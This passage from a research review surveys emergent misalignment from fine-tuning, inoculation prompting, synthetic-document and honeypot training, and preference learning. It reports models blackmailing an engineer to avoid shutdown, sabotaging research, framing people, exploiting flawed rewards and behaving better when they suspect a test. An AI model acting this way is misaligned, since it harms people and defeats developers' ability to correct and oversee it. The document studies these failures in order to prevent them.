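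They demonstrated this by deliberately building such mixtures. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to act as one of two characters, each answering questions under a different label and refusing the rest. Reinforcement learning on one label made the model use the corresponding character almost every time, which caused the drop to zero under the other label described at the start of the report. In another experiment, the labels were years, and training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but not on tasks marked 2026 or 2027. These experiments show that training can work this way, but it may not usually do so, because ordinary models may not divide so neatly into separate policies.

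The account is about reinforcement learning, but it extends naturally to imitation if the weights follow Bayes' rule. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight on policy *i*, and πᵢ(*y* | *x*) the probability that this policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*. After *n* examples, the odds between two policies are

$$\frac{w_i'}{w_j'} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_i(y_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_j(y_t \mid x_t)}.$$

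Suppose a helpful character starts out 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one, and the malicious one is twice as likely to write each insecure program. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the two characters become about equally likely. Ten more make the malicious character about 1,000 times as likely. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters are about equally likely to write it, so even many examples barely change the odds.

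A third character, one that sabotages code but is otherwise decent, would fit the insecure code as well as the malicious character does. The outcome therefore depends on how probable each character was under the model before fine-tuning. People who consistently sabotage code but are kind about everything else are probably rare in pretraining text.

Adding ordinary conversations to the training data penalizes the malicious character, but it also rewards the model for learning when to adopt it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chats. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous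 fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes for other dishes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless chats afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 such chats, the rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%.

### Where the misalignment appears

Even without such deliberate mixing, misalignment spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the center of the training data in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between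 distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

In a similar analysis, Zhang and colleagues used the models' activations before fine-tuning to explain 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions. That is a substantial share, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

The format of the training data also has a large effect. Li and colleagues kept the content of several datasets but changed the form, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming exercise, and this cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The finding helps explain why advice datasets tend to have stronger effects than insecure code, since advice more closely resembles the test questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of 18–39% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad advice, compared with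 6% for a coding version trained on insecure code.

These results are evidence against a single, universal mechanism for misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop very similar internal directions for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was only −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

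Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation, because prompting a model to act evil produces no such dependence on distance. That rules out the idea that fine-tuning has the same effect as telling the model to be evil. The finding is less of a problem for conditional policies, since a character tied to advice-like prompts would also appear more often on prompts that resemble them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that a model's training history affects the spread. Fine-tuning a model without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can make the effects of later fine-tuning under a particular system prompt spread more widely.

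The spread also depends on the model and on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no statistically significant drop in alignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Smaller changes in alignment might have gone undetected at that point, but stopping early looks like a precaution that sacrifices little task performance.

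*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. For each pair of domains, how much a model learned in the training domain predicted how much the behavior spread to the other, and this relationship was roughly the same across models and training settings. Changing the settings or adding regularization generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned, though updating only the last three layers sometimes could.

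### Inoculation prompting

Requesting insecure code for teaching can keep the code from implying malice, and developers can use the same effect deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction explains why the trait appears in the training examples, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

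Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits and used them in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to capitalize instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

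The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of exploiting flaws in a scoring system, and the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. The instruction is therefore useful when a dataset teaches both a useful skill and an unwanted trait, but it wouldn't make the code safe.

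*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the model, before training, gives a certain response to a neutral prompt, and *p*ₛ the probability that it gives the same response when the prompt also contains the inoculating instruction. If *r* is the reward that the training data imply for this response under the neutral prompt, the reward left to learn under the inoculating one is

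$$r_{\rm left} = r - \beta \ln\frac{p_s}{p_0},$$

where β is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more likely the instruction makes the response. If it raises the probability from 1% to 50%, the logarithm equals ln 50, or about 3.9, and training has that much less to account for by changing the model. An instruction that doesn't affect the response leaves the reward unchanged.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt stating that the model's code often has subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. They also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit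 to having any fixed prompt in training, since the model may tie what it learns to that prompt.

That would also help explain the method's main weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction restored, the models did so nearly every time. They also did so fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction with similar wording but the opposite meaning.

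Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that how closely a prompt's wording matches the inoculation prompt only partly predicts whether it brings a trait back. Prompts are more likely to bring the trait back if they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Inoculation therefore seems to make a trait conditional more than it prevents the model from learning it.

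Training on the model's own responses helps somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When they restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had generated its own training data, compared with 21.6% if another model had. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training some of its Claude models. It also cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection when models learn to exploit flawed rewards in reinforcement learning.

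### How broad is "broad"?

Many of these findings come from asking a model a few questions and having another language model score its answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the scoring model and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. A higher rate may also reflect a general loss of ability rather than a change in character.

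Their alternative measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, with 3,202 test items. It excludes items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so complying with requests for malware doesn't count as evidence that a model trained on insecure code has changed broadly. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviors they showed. Two models that both score 20% may therefore have learned different traits, and a developer who knows only the overall rate can't tell which trait to correct.

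Surface features can mislead researchers too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples. Most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the good and bad data. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Wang and colleagues had reported full recovery after about 200 good examples, a result worth repeating with matched lengths.

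*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* raises a more basic objection, that fine-tuning removes a filter on what the model learned in pretraining rather than giving it a harmful character. Wang and colleagues' experiments partly test this, because they included a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had little filter to lose. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on their misalignment measure, in a few specific areas, and showed no general misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model did, so removing a filter can't be the whole explanation.

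## Training on reasons and descriptions of character

Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have broad effects because the code suggests what kind of character would write it. Developers could use the same tendency by training on data that suggest a character they want. These data might pair a response with an explanation of why it is right, or describe the model's character in articles and stories.

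An explanation can favor one goal even when the demonstrated action fits several. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's email declines to forward an employee's private messages. It might respect privacy, expect to get caught, or avoid forwarding anything. Characters with any of these motives are about equally likely to decline, so in the Bayesian account of the previous section, the example barely changes the odds between them. If the assistant adds that the employee never agreed to share the messages, the odds shift towards the character that respects privacy. But a model could also learn to write such explanations without acting on them.

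### Refusals with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their shutdown. Tests like these, which give a model an opportunity and a motive to act badly, are called *honeypot evaluations*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then looked for training data that would fix the problem.

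The researchers first asked whether training had rewarded the behavior by accident or whether it had spread from training on other abilities. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, which consisted mostly of chats without tools, whereas the honeypots let the model send emails and act on its own. They think the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction, when safety training doesn't cover a situation. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high under its own name.

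The researchers tried to fix this by training on similar scenarios. They generated situations in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which another model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. They then measured how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on the refusals lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well.

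Next, they changed the assistant's responses by adding a system prompt during data generation. The prompt told the assistant, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training and again kept only refusals. The new responses discussed ethics more, and training on those from the best version of the prompt lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%. Expanding the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered it further, to about 1%.

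The difference between 15% and 3% is large for two datasets in which the assistant always refuses, but the responses differed in more than their reasons. In one published example from the better dataset, the assistant decides not to falsify performance data and plans to object to the unfair comparison and take the matter through proper channels. A model trained on such examples learns why it shouldn't misbehave and what to do instead.

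The researchers also tried a prompt telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Adding it before well-aligned responses during training reduced misalignment further. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, because the responses are the opposite of what the prompt encourages. If the prompt lowers the probability of an aligned response from 50% to 5%, then ln(*p*ₛ/*p*₀) in the inoculation formula is −2.3. The formula subtracts this term, so a negative value leaves the model more to learn.

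### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset consisted of "difficult advice" chats, in which the user, not the assistant, faces a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks what to do. The assistant's answers follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think, behave and weigh its priorities.

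In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than the staff can respond, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a threshold for acting without approval because the decision depends on facts it doesn't have and belongs to several teams. It then suggests letting the defenses take easily reversible measures immediately and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

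Three million tokens of such advice reduced misalignment in the honeypots as much as the 85-million-token dataset did. After this training, a model facing the blackmail scenario listed its options, rejected blackmail as coercion for its own benefit, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
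2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. Claude answered under a system prompt that encouraged responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

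The full process reduced misalignment to about 1%. Without improving the prompts, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, close to Sonnet 4's original 22%.

This last result complicates the idea that reasons are what matter. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written under a prompt that pointed to the constitution, and presumably many of them gave reasons. Yet they hardly helped. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the recommended actions or the fit between them, and the experiment doesn't separate these. (The reasons in question are the explanations that users see, since the researchers switched off the model's private reasoning in these datasets.)

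### Why similar training weakens a test

A honeypot evaluation is useful because a model's behavior in a few scenarios is evidence of how it will behave in many others. For example, a developer might use blackmail scenarios to judge how a model handles many kinds of temptation. If the model has never trained on anything similar, a drop in blackmail suggests that it has improved on many of these kinds, but a model trained on thousands of near copies of the scenarios may have improved only on blackmail.

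Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released Claude models trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from this training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

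The advice data are better in this respect, because a model trained on them can succeed in the honeypots only by generalizing from chat to action and from a user's dilemma to its own. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots.

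Even so, the researchers compared many versions of their datasets on the same three scenarios. Picking the best version this way favors data that happen to suit those scenarios, so the lowest rates would probably be somewhat higher on other scenarios.

### Documents about the constitution

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) trains a model on generated articles, stories, and other texts that resemble its pretraining data, instead of on chats. A document can describe a behavior without demonstrating it. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed exploiting flawed rewards but contained no examples of a model doing so.

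*Teaching Claude Why* first tested fiction as training data. The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in line with the constitution, then fine-tuned it on generic chats. It was significantly less misaligned than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots.

They also built a large collection of documents about the constitution. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, divided each into subtypes (such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress), and wrote several documents for each subtype. A new copy of Claude rewrote every draft, and a filter removed those that didn't fit the constitution. They instructed Claude to write in a range of tones, including critical ones, but never to include a quotation in which Claude misbehaves.

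Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the earlier experiments because it covers only the blackmail test and because these models began as base models with a little generic chat training. More text helped throughout the tested range, which extended to about 350 million tokens.

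Some of the stories portrayed good "mental health". Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, and the narration described their inner lives. Adding about 12,000 such stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehavior in honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked.

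The researchers also turned sets of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that pretraining has accustomed models to learning facts from documents, and that a chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant invents things.

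*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models absorb a claim better when the training documents state it directly and agree with each other, and that realism matters much less. A developer who wants a model to learn a principle should therefore worry more about contradictions between documents than about how realistic each one is.

### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

To test whether later training would undo the effect of the documents, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitution documents and then on either generic examples, high-quality examples of harmless behavior, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The advantage from the documents and the better fine-tuning data persisted, and the researchers report that combining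 these with reinforcement learning gave a better final model.

The reinforcement learning in this test used environments that target harmlessness, which the researchers chose because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment. The result shows that the gains survive training that also tends to reduce misalignment. It is weaker evidence that they would survive long training on coding or math, where nothing rewards good character. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it.

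A separate experiment changed the reinforcement learning environments, most of which consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model, with little or no system prompt. The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, but mixing in these environments still made the model improve faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant amount.

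This fits the earlier experiments on coverage. If none of the safety examples include tools, "behave well in plain chats" explains the data as well as "behave well" does. Adding tools to the prompt makes the narrower rule fit less well. But the system prompts changed too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

### Documents built from test questions

The case for training on documents looks weaker in other studies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on how its pretraining text portrays AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

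Each question in their test described a scenario and offered two actions, one aligned and the other misaligned but useful for many possible goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AIs in similar situations. In one set of documents, the AIs chose the aligned action, and in the other, they chose the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the AIs avoided the alternative.

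| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Aligned documents helped far more than removing discussion of AI did, perhaps because a model that has read little about AI in difficult situations has no example to follow. The effect also carried over to 1,503 questions drawn from a textbook, although none of the documents were generated for them. Like the earlier questions, these were two-way choices about AI safety.

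The benefit lasted through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs. With an instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on these documents also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and it did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

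### What faded in a larger model

In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and questions that require reasoning. The experiment, which OpenAI ran, omitted safety training to avoid hiding or amplifying the documents' effect.

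On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected, with those trained on the aligned documents scoring best and those trained on the misaligned ones worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The differences between the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly disappeared on seven chat evaluations, which covered deception, blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and other behavior. The two models scored about the same on five of the evaluations. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat evaluation as the model trained on neither set of documents. On agentic tests, such as coding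 tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI also found that alignment improved on every chat evaluation except blackmail during reinforcement learning, although this training did not target safety. On tests unlike the documents, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than which documents a model was trained on.

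### Why the results differ

The two companies used similar amounts of text, so quantity is not the obvious explanation. Almost everything else differed.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution, stories about good character | AIs choosing the aligned action in scenarios based on test questions | A subset of the same scenario documents |
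| Amount | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Generic or harmlessness examples, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Fine-tuning and preference pairs, some about safety | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, none for safety |
| Comparison with misaligned documents | No | Yes | Yes |

The scenario documents also gave reasons, so reasons alone can't explain the difference. They explained a fictional AI's choices one at a time, while the constitution documents describe a connected set of principles and attribute many of them to Claude, the character that later training also develops. A model might treat the scenarios as facts about AIs in stories and the constitution documents as facts about itself.

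Later training could matter just as much. Anthropic followed its documents with training that rewarded harmless behavior, which may have strengthened any effect the documents had. Nothing in OpenAI's experiment strengthened the effect in this way. The o4-mini-like model also began with much higher alignment scores on the multiple-choice questions than the small models had, which left less room for improvement. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it would be wrong to read the OpenAI result as a failed replication of Anthropic's.

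Timing may also matter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, so the model trains on many examples of the constitution's values applied to ordinary text. One 3-billion-parameter model received the reflections throughout pretraining, and another received the same ones only near the end.

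The early version followed the constitution better and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that were unlike anything in the reflections. The late version's choices in those dilemmas were no safer than those of a model trained without reflections. The early version's advantage there was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one trained on 500 billion. Late reflections were still enough to make the model resist attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers.

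Tice and colleagues found less reason to start early. After fine-tuning, their model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in an extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, did so 15.2% of the time. Their questions closely matched the documents, while the dilemmas in the other study did not. Adding documents late may be enough to teach a model the answers to familiar questions but not to change how it ranks its values in new ones.

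Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the later chat examples were ordinary answers instead of ones showing the same character as the reflections. Anthropic's models had a related weakness. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, because the documents had taught them about a character they did not fully identify with.

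### Reciting a trait and acting on it

Google DeepMind met a wider version of this gap when its interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. The team generated documents such as blog posts, emails and forum threads that describe a Gemini with these traits, as well as chats in which the assistant shows them. To measure knowledge, they asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the list. To measure behavior, they used four tests unlike the training chats, each of which contained a single question and answer:

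- A model playing a therapist talks to a client whose delusions escalate.
- An agent can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule.
- An agent with access to email faces a threat to its goals or its autonomy.
- Another model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a trait.

The documents improved knowledge of the traits much more than the chats did. The first models trained on documents could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better in most of the behavioral tests, and their gains often added to those from the chats. The chats helped in all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant.

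The team suspects that its early documents forced the traits into situations where they didn't belong. If nearly every text has the form "in situation X, Gemini does Y", a model can lower its loss by learning "always do Y". A better source document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team also decided in advance which trait each new text would show, which action would show it, and why that action expresses the trait. They didn't test these changes separately. They also removed repeated surface patterns from the data.

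In Anthropic's results, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, but those models had trained on different amounts of text. More documents could improve recall and behavior separately, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the constitution leads a model to follow it.

Another version of the shipping experiment described earlier tests the connection more directly. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that required only five. The models learned those five with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

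The models generalized somewhat from description to action, but many of the documents contained worked examples. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two clauses with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. They also invented a version of Python and trained models on documents about its rules. Fine-tuning these models on code that used half of the rules made them less likely to follow the other half.

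Reinforcement learning widened the gap between what models knew about the charter and how they acted. When models were trained on cases that fit both the charter and profit, the charter documents made much less difference to their later choices after reinforcement learning (8%) than after supervised fine-tuning (34%). Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the options, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

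In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where the documents backfired. An inoculation prompt tells a model that exploiting flawed rewards is acceptable, which can keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learns to exploit them. Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that presented such exploits as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model then described the exploits favorably, even under pressure to reverse its position.

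After reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks, the model trained on the documents nevertheless became more misaligned than models trained without them. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The documents were supposed to weaken the link between exploits and misalignment, but they may have strengthened it.

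A second set of documents linked the exploits to a new preference for judging actions by their consequences. This time, learning the exploits did make the model reason that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but their result gives developers a reason to be careful when they interview a model about its values, because its answers can change long before the associations that shape its later learning do.

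### Other explanations for the gains

Part of the apparent effect of training on reasons may come from higher-quality responses. In Anthropic's advice data, the final rewrite made the largest difference of any step, and Google DeepMind recommends saving the best model for criticism and rewriting. A cleaner test would change only the explanation and keep the response quality and recommended action fixed. For example, one dataset could give the real reason for refusing to falsify data, and another could give an irrelevant comment that is equally polished and the same length. If both worked, the reasons themselves would explain less of the effect.

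The topic of the documents may also matter more than their message. In OpenAI's chat evaluations, the model trained on aligned documents did better than the model trained without either set, but the model trained on misaligned documents usually did too. OpenAI suggests that both sets made alignment more salient, so the model learned good behavior more easily in later training. The pretraining study found a similar pattern. After fine-tuning, its model trained on misaligned documents chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did.

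Anthropic's experiments have no such comparison, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% could come from training on hundreds of millions of tokens of text about AI ethics, regardless of the conclusions in that text. The difference in results between the two refusal datasets is harder to explain this way, because both datasets cover the same kind of dilemma.

Models might also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two measures of this awareness. *Unprompted* awareness is how often a model mentions being tested without being asked about it, and *prompted* awareness is how well it distinguishes tests from real use when asked. If a model behaves well only when it identifies a situation as a likely test, its test score doesn't predict its behavior in real use.

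Training on thousands of synthetic honeypots could make a model better at recognizing honeypots, so this risk seems greatest when the training data resemble the test. OpenAI points out that documents about AI safety might have a similar effect. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. They could still have recognized that the situation was artificial.

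Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that showed almost no misbehavior in tests but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the activations related to awareness. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Measuring awareness before and after each kind of training would show whether it rises along with the scores.

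A model that has lost some of its abilities can also appear to have good character. Google DeepMind's early training on documents often damaged the model's general skills, and synthetic chats without tool calls sometimes made it worse at using tools. A model damaged in this way may fail to carry out a harmful action, or give a false reason for not trying, and a test will count either as a refusal. The team reduced the problem by starting from a pretrained model and mixing ordinary chats into the fine-tuning data.

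## What preference pairs teach

A model learns from the differences between the two responses in a preference pair, not from what they share. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, and both responses are honest and cautious, but the one marked as better has bullet points. Pairs like this are evidence that bullet points are better than paragraphs, but no number of them would show that honesty is better than dishonesty.

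### From comparisons to a loss

The standard description of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number for how good the response is. The probability that a judge prefers response *y*_w (the winner) to *y*_l (the loser) is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

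Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these win rates, so comparisons can't show whether either response is good in absolute terms.

A separate reward model learns the function *r* that makes the recorded preferences most probable. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, uses the language model's own probabilities to define the reward instead:

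$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives response *y*, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy. *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula goes into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is the DPO loss:

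$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better response and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.63. Because the DPO loss depends only on the better response's ratio relative to the worse one's, it would fall just as much if the better response became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely.

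Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyze a simplified model that scores responses by features such as accuracy, length or number of emojis. The quantity inside σ then becomes

$$\beta \sum_k \Delta\theta_k\,\big(\phi_k(x,y_w) - \phi_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

where φ_k measures feature *k* in a response and Δθ_k is how far training has moved that feature's weight. If two responses match on a feature, its term is zero and the pair provides no reason to change its weight.

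### When length predicts the label

In most pairs, the two responses differ in several ways. A set of pairs is *confounded* if a feature that shouldn't matter tends to accompany the one that should. Suppose a developer wants to teach accuracy and collects 1,000 pairs in which the accurate response always wins. If the accurate response is also the longer one in 980 of them, a rule that prefers the longer response is right 98% of the time.

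The developer now adds 200 pairs in which the accurate response is shorter. The length rule is right on 980 of 1,200 pairs, or about 82%.

| Pairs added | Accurate response longer | Accurate response shorter | Length rule correct | Lowest loss from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 20 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 980 | 220 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 960 | 980 | 980 | 50% | 0.69 |

The last column gives the lowest average loss for a model that uses only which response is longer. A model that uses accuracy can get close to zero loss in every row. In the original data, switching from length to accuracy reduces the loss by at most 0.10. With 200 more pairs, the possible reduction is almost five times as large.

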